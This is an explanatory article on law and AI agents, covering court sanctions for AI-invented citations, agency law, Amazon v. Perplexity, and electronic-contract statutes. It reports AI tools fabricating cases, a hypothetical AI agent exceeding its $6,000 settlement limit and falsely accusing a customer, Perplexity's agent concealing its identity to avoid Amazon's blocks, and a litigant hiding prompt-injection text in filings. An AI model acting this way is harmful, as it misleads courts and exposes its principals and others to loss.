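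In Lnu v. Blanche, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The lawyers had passed off invented material as typing errors, a defence in which the judges saw "no upside", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The suspension could easily cost an immigration lawyer who depends on appeals more than the fine, so the size of a fine alone is a poor guide to how severe an order is.

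### Why a client who cannot be fined can still lose the case

Rule 11(c)(5) bars a court from imposing a monetary sanction on a represented party for a legal argument that existing law does not support. Clients hire lawyers because they cannot judge such arguments themselves, so the lawyer should pay. A court can still fine a client for filing a case to harass someone or for making factual claims without evidence. It can also penalize a client for an unsupported legal argument in other ways, including by dismissing the case.

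Clarke used this gap in Couvrette. He refused to make the plaintiffs pay but dismissed their claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. He reasoned that Couvrette shared the responsibility. The defendants had described her as a frequent self-represented litigant who had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and nobody on her side offered evidence to the contrary. Her silence and Brigandi's, Clarke wrote, "speaks volumes", according to the ABA Journal. An inference from silence is fairly weak support for ending a lawsuit that began in 2021. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI himself, but that doesn't establish who did. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026, after also losing on the defendants' counterclaim.

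In the New York case *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), the client, Affable Avenue, lost without any finding that it had done something wrong. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable and other businesses over trademarks and unfair competition. Judge Katherine Polk Failla described how Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the claims in a brief where 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, spotted the errors and gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief before telling the judge.

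Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his answer, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient libraries and attributed to the Mata decision a sentence that does not appear in it. While waiting for the sanctions hearing, he proposed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case. At the hearing, he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations in the first brief himself. He had run the brief through several AI programs instead.

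In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. The amount it must pay Flycatcher will be decided later. Courts in that region consider five factors before ending a case as a punishment:

- whether the misconduct was in bad faith
- how much it harmed the other side
- whether it formed a pattern
- whether and when anyone corrected it
- whether it is likely to happen again

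Failla assessed all five factors by looking at Feldman's conduct. None of the factors concerns what the client knew. She relied on Link v. Wabash Railroad, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer's acts bind the client who chose that lawyer.

The rule has a sound basis, because if clients could escape their lawyers' mistakes, opponents who had no say in choosing the lawyer would bear the consequences. But Rule 11 limits a sanction to what deterrence requires, and it is hard to see why Feldman would fear his client's default more than a large fine or his own suspension. Failla wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions, but did not explain why ordering Affable to hire another lawyer would have been inadequate. The Sixth Circuit had a new lawyer take over in Farris, though that was a criminal appeal.

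The Oregon Court of Appeals let the client's appeal continue in *Williams v. Honl* (2026). In January it had struck her opening brief and asked why it should not dismiss the appeal. In April it ordered her attorneys to pay the other side $8,044.25 in fees and gave her 28 days to file a new brief. This seems a better division of the penalty than the one in *Flycatcher*. In *Flycatcher*, though, Feldman had ignored repeated warnings, and a court may have little choice but to end a case if the same lawyer stays on and keeps filing fake citations.

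A client who loses a case this way can sue the lawyer for malpractice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* suggests this is probably Affable's remaining remedy. The client generally has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that a careful lawyer would have got a better result. Failla's opinion gives Affable plenty of evidence of carelessness, but Affable would also have to show that its motion or its defence at trial would have succeeded, at least in part. If Flycatcher's claims were strong, the default cost Affable little, so the malpractice claim is worth little.

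A malpractice judgment would not guarantee payment. In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. She noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 by June 2026, and Clarke ordered him to show why this was not contempt. If Couvrette sued Brigandi, he could also point to Clarke's finding that she shared the blame.

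### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database and lawyers for 587, according to a count by Vaquill (2026). Courts usually penalize self-represented litigants less severely than lawyers. In Brownfield, the opposing party asked for $7,000 and the court ordered the self-represented litigant to pay $500. In Strong v. United States, in November 2025, the plaintiff cited nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. The judge could not confirm that AI was the cause and only warned him that he could face sanctions next time, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another court found that a plaintiff had broken its local rule by not disclosing his use of AI, but it did not sanction him because he had no lawyer and had received no earlier warning, according to *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025).

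Courts have good reasons to treat self-represented litigants mildly. They have no legal training, often cannot afford the databases that lawyers use, and may not know that a chatbot can make up a case. A fine of a few thousand dollars could also keep poorer people out of court. Self-represented litigants who file fake cases cause trouble for others but mainly harm their own case, while a lawyer who does so also harms a client who trusted them.

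The best argument against leniency towards self-represented litigants is the trouble they can cause their opponents, who have to look up every invented case and usually pay a lawyer to do so. These litigants also have no licence to lose, so a court that will not fine them has few other ways to discourage them. Rule 11(c)(5) doesn't prevent such fines, since it protects only represented parties. An opponent who cannot recover its costs from the litigant may look elsewhere, as Nippon Life has by suing OpenAI.

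A warning for a first offence and a penalty for a second is a sensible compromise, and many courts seem to be heading that way. But some have gone straight to harsher penalties. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that in June 2023, eight days before the Mata ruling, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and awarded fees and costs in a case with two fabricated citations. According to the State of Oregon, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a proceeding after the people who had brought it admitted to AI fabrications in their petition and then, less than 12 hours later, filed a document containing more.

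In Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, a Connecticut case from August 2026, a self-represented litigant deliberately put hidden text in court papers, aimed at AI systems that might read them. A person would not see the text, but a program reading the file could treat it as an instruction, for example to summarise the filing favourably. The litigant lost the right to file electronically. That penalty suits the offence better than a fine would, because printing a filing removes the hidden text.

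The repair firm's owner would probably get a warning or a penalty of a few hundred dollars for the two invented cases. If the AI agent filed another invented case after the warning, a judge would have little reason to be lenient, because the owner would have known about the problem and left the agent running.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) used Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers submit such filings. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept the 114 cases, decided since June 2023, that involved lawyers or paralegals. She identified the lawyers and their firms from the court orders, or from court records when an order did not name them, and looked up the size of each firm. When more than one firm worked on a case, she counted only those the court had faulted, for a total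 of 129 firms and government offices.

Half were lawyers practising alone, 39.5% were firms with two to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. The faulty filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. Only 34 of the orders named an AI tool, and 18 of those named ChatGPT. Six named a product from Westlaw, a research service sold to lawyers.

The finding that 90% of the firms were small does not show that small firms make more of these errors. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. To compare error rates, one would need to know how many filings small and large firms submit and how many of those use AI. Large firms may also catch more fakes before filing, or quietly withdraw a faulty paper before a judge writes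 about it. Pfefferkorn attributes the pattern to heavy caseloads and little support in small practices, which is plausible, but the database cannot be used to test it.

She left out 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, more than the number involving lawyers. Self-represented litigants' cases made up 58% of the combined total in her download and 60% in Vaquill's count a year later.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

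The number of recorded cases has kept growing, although Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, once hoped that publicity around one early case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Charlotin had listed 116 cases from 12 countries by late May 2025, 20 of them from that month. His total was about 712 in December 2025, 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026.

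Charlotin's database can't show that sanctions are failing. It counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It doesn't count fakes that nobody noticed or AI-assisted filings that contained no errors. Shah and Levy's sample of complaints indicates that AI use in court papers has grown quickly over the same period. If AI-assisted filings grow tenfold and fakes grow fivefold, the error rate has halved even though the list of cases is much longer.

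Courts and opponents have also become better at finding fakes, and an opponent who finds one may recover legal fees. Charlotin has developed a program that checks citations, and as his database becomes better known, more people are likely to send him cases. This would make the database grow even if lawyers became more careful.

The pace of growth is more informative than the total. The database grew by roughly three entries a day between May and December 2025, then by about five a day from December to May and from May to October 2026. If AI use kept rising during 2026, the steady pace could mean fewer errors per AI-assisted filing, either because sanctions are having an effect or because AI tools are inventing fewer cases. The pace could also be steady because judges no longer bother to write about a familiar problem, or because Charlotin has a backlog of cases to add.

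Totals of the penalties are even less reliable. Shadow AI Watch (2026) repeats an estimate that US courts imposed at least $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, including a $30,000 penalty from the Sixth Circuit, apparently in Whiting v. City of Athens. The estimate includes only $250 for February, but Robinson's fines in Lexos that month came to $12,000.

The typical penalty is small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Some of the other entries record only a warning, so a lawyer who gets caught has a good chance of paying nothing. Public embarrassment and the risk of discipline may matter more than the money.

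Some people repeat the misconduct even after a warning. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. Feldman repeated it when a sanctions hearing was already scheduled. Repeat offenders are a small minority, but sanctions should deter them most, because they know from experience that courts notice.

Deterrence also works poorly on people who don't think they are taking a risk. Someone who invents a case on purpose can weigh the penalty against the benefit, but many of these lawyers believed the cases were real or meant to check them later. Pfefferkorn doubts that lawyers will heed warnings until each of them has to confront the problem personally, through a declaration in each case and compulsory training. Even then, she expects some to sign the declaration and cite fake cases anyway.

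A better test would be to take a random sample of filings from each year, including those no judge had criticised, look up every citation, and compare the error rate before and after well-publicised sanctions or new rules. Comparing courts with different rules over the same months would help separate the effect of sanctions from improvements in the tools, though not completely.

### What the new verification rules add

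Courts have also started to require filers to certify their citations. Florida amended its court rules in 2026 so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Connecticut has a verification rule in section 4-9 of its Practice Book, the rules of its state courts. Individual federal judges had already issued related orders. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* describes an order by Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania that requires both lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose generative AI use and certify their citations. In Texas, Chief Judge Randy Crane used a general order to remind filers of their existing duties.

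For lawyers, such rules add little to the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 already requires. The Florida wording may be somewhat stricter, because the signer promises that the authorities exist, while Rule 11 concerns what the signer believes after inquiry. Read literally, the Florida rule would apply even to a lawyer who properly checked a citation in a database that was wrong, though this will rarely happen.

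Rules that require a signed verification before filing could make more difference to self-represented litigants, whom judges often let off because nobody had warned them. The verification serves as a warning and shows them what to check while they still can. It also makes it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, so courts will probably treat a first offence more severely.

A verification rule does not cover every error, because a real, accurately cited case may still not support the argument. The Ninth Circuit insisted in Lnu that a competent lawyer must "read and reason" as well as confirm that a case exists. Some people will also sign the verification as routinely as they sign the paper itself, and an AI agent that prepares a filing can fill in the verification too. Courts could instead ask the filer to attach a copy of each authority or a working link to it. An AI agent could do that too,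 but a clerk or an opponent could then check within minutes whether the cases exist.

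## Does the law treat an AI agent as an agent, a tool or a person?

US law currently treats an AI agent as a tool, like a typewriter. A court could instead treat it as a legal agent, like an employee sent to negotiate, or as a legal person that answers for itself, as a company does. The choice affects how much the user can lose and whom the other side can sue. Judges who apply Rule 11 don't have to make that choice, because a human has to sign every paper. But an email accepting a settlement or a click placing an order has no comparable signature, so a court needs another reason to count it as the user's act.

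### How agency law attributes one person's act to another

Courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define agency as a relationship, agreed to by both sides, in which someone acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting, illustrates the need for control in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* with a case about a website. A sponsor had given the site's operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what he published, so the sponsor was not legally responsible for an allegedly defamatory message that the operator posted.

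A legal agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This authority can cover details that nobody discussed. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who hears at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and pays FedEx $150 to deliver it, although other carriers charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to choose FedEx, because the deadline is tight and the instruction leaves the method open.

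Outsiders usually can't see a principal's instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. This exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent has authority. In CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express, which DeMott describes, a man with a Recovery Express email address bought old railcars and paid with a cheque for more than $115,000 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given the man the address. The court held that the address showed some connection with the company but no power to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, even a night watchman with a company address could commit the firm to a contract.

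Outsiders are more likely to win when the legal agent holds a position that normally carries the power in question. In 1917, the Edison record company lost a case over an agent it had sent to hire singers for recitals. The company had told him to offer only payment that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional fees. Such fees were standard in the music business, and the singers had no reason to suspect that his authority was limited.

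A principal can also accept an unauthorised act after learning of it, which lawyers call ratification. The principal can do this by saying so or by keeping the benefits of the deal while knowing the relevant facts. The act then counts as if the principal had authorised it from the start. A principal generally can't ratify only the favourable parts of a deal.

An employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability does not cover a "frolic", in which employees pursue a course of their own that is not meant to serve the employer at all.

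Some acts also can't be delegated at all, so a legal agent's performance of them doesn't count as the principal's. The Lexos ruling confirmed that the inquiry a lawyer must make before signing a brief is one of them, so a lawyer could not hand it to an AI agent even if the law recognised AI agents as legal agents.

### Why a computer program does not qualify

Under the Restatement, only a person can be a legal agent, but "person" includes companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. Humans meet this requirement easily. Even a minor who could not make a binding contract for themselves can make one for a principal. A program does not qualify, however capable it is, because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. DeMott describes a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

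In DeMott's view, the user therefore bears the consequences of a malfunction, even one that neither the designer nor the user anticipated. The user can't argue that the program went on a frolic. The statutes on electronic transactions also treat such programs as tools.

DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that operate within fixed constraints. A modern AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so the comparison with a typewriter is weaker now. But the law never excluded programs for lack of intelligence. A company has no mind of its own but can be a legal agent because people can sue it and collect from it. Nobody can sue an AI agent, even though AI agents have become far more capable since 2006.

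### How the choice would affect the repair firm

The owner of the repair firm told the AI agent not to settle for more than $6,000, but it agreed to pay $9,000. Suppose it also falsely accused the customer of fraud in an email to a supplier.

| If the law treated the AI agent as | The $9,000 settlement | The false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | It binds the owner as the owner's own act | The owner pays if the owner was careless |
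| A legal agent or employee | It binds the owner if the customer reasonably relied on something the owner did, or if the owner ratifies it | The owner pays if a careful employee would not have sent it |
| A legal person | It binds the owner within the AI agent's authority; beyond that, the customer can sue the AI agent | The AI agent pays if it has money, and the owner may also have to pay as its employer |

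On the settlement, the owner would be better off if the AI agent were a legal agent. The $6,000 limit means it had no actual authority, so the customer would have to show apparent authority. Under the CSX decision, using the firm's email address would not be enough by itself. But an owner who lets the AI agent conduct the whole negotiation has done more than Recovery Express did, and the customer could not see the $6,000 limit, just as the singers could not see Edison's. The customer would probably win, but would first have to argue about what the owner had done. If the AI agent is a tool, authority is irrelevant, though the owner might still have other defences, such as an obvious mistake.

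Under agency law, an outsider who can't prove that a legal agent had authority can usually sue the agent personally for wrongly claiming it. That remedy is worthless against a program with no money. If the law treated AI agents as legal agents but gave them nothing to pay with, users could rely on secret limits on their agents' authority to avoid being bound, and their counterparties would bear the loss. This is a good practical reason to keep treating AI agents as tools in contract cases.

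The false accusation has the opposite result. An employer must pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer chose and supervised them well, but someone who uses a tool generally pays only for their own carelessness. The owner might therefore avoid liability for an email that would have made them liable if a human assistant had written it.

Desai and Riedl mention a business founder who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers. If the software were a legal agent without authority to offer those prices, he would have ratified its offers. If it were a tool, he may have been keeping his own promises.

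### Judging the people behind the program

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) call AI programs "agents" by analogy and regard the people and organisations that use them as the responsible parties. They argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. In their view, if an AI agent makes a contract, the principal can't object that they did not know what the agent was doing.

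Many laws make liability depend on what someone knew or meant, so harm caused by a program with no intentions might leave nobody liable. "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions," by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes two solutions that exist elsewhere in the law. A court could presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intentions and compare conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. The people who design, maintain and implement the program would have to act reasonably, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

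Ayres and Balkin argue that the law uses subjective tests mostly to protect human freedom. In Counterman v. Colorado, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Without that requirement, people might hold back from lawful speech for fear of a mistaken prosecution. This reason for using a subjective test doesn't apply to a program, because it has no such freedom to protect.

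The penalty, however, falls on a person, who does have freedom to protect. Someone who uses an AI agent to apply for a benefit might give up if a careless error could lead to a conviction for making a false statement. The proposal is more convincing for damages, which often depend on carelessness anyway, than for crimes. Ayres and Balkin would themselves keep most of the ordinary rules for a person who publishes defamatory text from a chatbot, but add a duty to take reasonable steps to verify it. They expect that duty to shrink if chatbots rarely make things up, because relying on them would then be reasonable.

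### Controlling software by other means

Besides paying for a human agent's misconduct, a principal can try to prevent it by rewarding good work, watching what the agent does, and dismissing or suing an agent who disobeys. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that these methods may fail with software. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the AI agent may use, how often it must report back or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

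A human agent's duty of loyalty, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, would fill some of those gaps, but an AI agent has no salary or savings to lose. AI agents are also hard to monitor because they work at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including better ways to see what they are doing and rules about who is liable.

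Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that rules for humans do not transfer directly to software. But they think Kolt is too pessimistic, because engineers can restrict a program in ways that no employer can restrict a person. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as setting the limits of authority and preventing rogue actions.

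Part of their solution is the application programming interface, or API, which lets one program have another carry out certain permitted actions. They also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want. They argue that current alignment work lacks an equivalent of the legal agent's duty of loyalty, and that developers should add one. Better explanations of what an AI agent has done, or is about to do, would also help users reverse or prevent mistakes.

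Their approach would have solved only part of the repair firm's problem. The owner's bank could have refused any payment above $6,000, whatever the AI agent decided, which is more reliable than an employee's promise to obey. But an email saying "we accept" can create the debt before anyone tries to pay it, and an email system will deliver the message without checking it. Technical limits work best when an act has to pass through an interface that can check it. An AI agent that uses websites through a browser, as a human customer would, can also bypass the interface that a business built for other programs.

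### Amazon v. Perplexity

That happened in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out how it works:

1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon in the ordinary way.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
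3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out on the page.

Every request that Perplexity's Comet Assistant sends to Amazon comes from the user's computer. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon alleged the Assistant logged into customers' accounts, compared products and submitted orders. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, and later tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text with which software identifies itself to a website. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

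Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

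On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a court order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had let the Assistant use their accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

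At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. He then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon's computers, and held that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and he called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

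Smith also relied on Van Buren, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system. On that description, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. In an earlier case that seemed to help Amazon, the Ninth Circuit had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook. But according to Ropes & Gray, the court in that case mostly addressed authorisation and assumed access without much analysis.

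The judges resolved any remaining doubt against Amazon under the rule of lenity, by which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who gains or causes access, so Amazon's claim under it failed too. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

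The court interpreted "access" in two statutes and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. The case has gone back to the trial court. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. He did not decide whether an order placed by the Assistant binds the shopper. The result might differ for an AI agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from the developer's servers.

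A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to restrict its customers through terms of service. Those terms could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray notes that the Ninth Circuit favored the data company hiQ's computer-access argument against LinkedIn, but hiQ later agreed to a judgment for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't show whose tool it is, because the shopper chose the goal and Perplexity's servers determined the steps. The court decided between the shopper and Perplexity largely by looking at which computer contacted Amazon. That test is reasonable for a law about hacking, but poor for deciding who is responsible for a false statement or a bad contract. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, the shopper could give the same instruction and get the same result, but Perplexity might then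 have "accessed" Amazon.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, expects courts to look closely at what providers do for their users. He warns that at some undefined point the provider will become the one who acted. The ruling helped Perplexity by treating the shopper as the one who acted, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers. Under the same reasoning, a user whose AI agent filed a court document would be the one who filed it.

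### Giving duties to the AI agent itself

All the proposals above put legal duties on humans or their organisations. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes also putting legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design AI agents that comply. These AI agents would be loyal to their principals only within the law and would refuse illegal instructions. The proposal covers future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, especially in government. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so making the principal liable may not prevent abuse there.

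Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They present their proposal as a complement to holding developers, deployers and users liable.

A law-following AI agent working for the repair firm should have refused to state that the safety inspection had taken place. It would not have stopped at $6,000, because a $9,000 settlement is legal. It might also have missed the two invented cases, because an AI agent that mistook a fake case for a real one would not detect that it was misleading the court. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the broader objection that obeying existing law may not be enough, because billions of AI agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together cause serious harm.

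### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their proposal with the invention of corporate personhood. But an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights, whereas full legal personhood would usually let it own property, make contracts in its own name and be sued. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. In 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them, according to *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

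Several US states have moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals and natural features. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. An Ohio bill from 2025, House Bill 469, would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Such laws change little for now, because courts already treat programs as tools. Their main effect is to stop courts and agencies from taking a different view later. A state that bans AI personhood still has to decide whether the user, the deployer or the developer is responsible.

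The best argument for some limited form of personhood concerns AI agents that nobody supervises. *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* describes how an AI agent could come to operate without a human behind it. If such an agent held its own money, its victims could claim compensation from that money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding humans accountable will not be enough as AI agents run for longer with less monitoring. A capable AI agent that pursues goals would avoid harmful conduct if the penalty interfered with those goals, whether or not it has a mind. Deterrence requires a reliable way to tell AI agents apart, because penalizing the wrong one would not deter the one that caused the harm.

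The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan on the grounds that an AI agent has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Giving the agent money would answer the first half of his objection only if the law required enough to cover the harm. Otherwise, a business could put its riskiest work in the name of an AI agent with an almost empty account. Desai and Riedl fear that personhood would create this kind of liability shield. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way by suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

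Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Companies, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself but has no legal status, and sometimes nobody identifiable is responsible for it. Making it a legal person would not provide a human to hold responsible.

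Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Phantom Agent* by separating legal status from attribution. A court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign the consequences to a developer, deployer or user, without making the agent a person. This seems sufficient when someone can be found to answer for the act, as is normally the case in formal proceedings. A court can strike a paper that no lawyer or party will sign, and a licensing office can reject a form with no applicant. There is no such safeguard for someone who has made a deal by email with an AI agent that nobody admits to running.

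## When an AI agent signs or clicks "agree", who is bound?

When it is clear who runs an AI agent, US law since 1999 has started from the rule that a person who uses a program to make a contract is a party to that contract, even if they never looked at it. The rule comes from statutes whose drafters had online shops and automatic ordering systems in mind. It works well when the agent does what its user wanted, but the answer is much less clear when the agent buys the wrong thing or agrees to the wrong price.

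### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for state legislatures, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, to give electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's blog post *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct, such as negotiating by email. The act removes some objections to electronic deals and leaves everything else to the ordinary rules, and its drafters stressed that it was not a general law of contract.

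Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". An online shop's ordering system fits this definition, as does an AI agent that places an order by itself. An AI agent that drafts an email for its user to read and send does not, at least for that email. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. In their official comments, the drafters call it a tool and say its user is responsible for the results because it has no will of its own. They foresaw that AI might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to take account of them. That suggestion favours keeping modern AI agents within UETA, which keeps their users bound.

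Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can show this, such as proof that only that person had the password. The drafters treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, so nobody can attribute a signature to the machine. In one of their examples, a buyer programs a computer to order goods when it receives stock figures within set limits. Both the order and the buyer's name at the bottom of it are attributable to the buyer.

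Section 14 deals with the objection that nobody meant to make the contract. Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms, and a program and a human can form one too. According to the drafters, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to buy running shoes, and it clicks "place order" on a shop's website. The lack of human review does not void the order (section 14), and the click counts as the user's (section 9). Not having seen the page is a weak excuse, because contract law has long held people to documents they signed without reading. But section 14 leaves the content of the contract to other law, so a user can be bound to buy the shoes and still dispute a clause in the shop's terms.

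Proskauer points out a weakness in the drafters' account of intention, which assumes that the same intention lies behind programming a system and using it. That was reasonable for a company that set up its own ordering system, but today a developer trains and configures an AI agent and someone else uses it. The developer could make the agent favour shops that pay for the privilege. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch would free the user from a purchase, but expects harder cases where the two intentions differ more.

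### The federal condition

Congress passed a similar law, E-SIGN, in 2000, which is codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004). Under E-SIGN, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent is slightly clearer than UETA's because it refers to the absence of human review "at the time of the action or response". A program therefore still counts as an electronic agent if its user set a budget beforehand or reads the log afterward.

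E-SIGN has no test for when an action is legally attributable to someone, so a court has to look elsewhere. In most states, it can use section 9 of UETA, which a state may apply in place of E-SIGN. New York's own statute does not mention electronic agents, so E-SIGN's attribution condition could matter most there. A New York judge could ask only who ran the program, in which case the shopper pays for the shoes. The judge could also ask whether the program stayed within its instructions. A shopper who had set a limit of $100 might then escape a purchase at £250, one of Proskauer's examples.

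### Can a user undo the AI agent's mistake?

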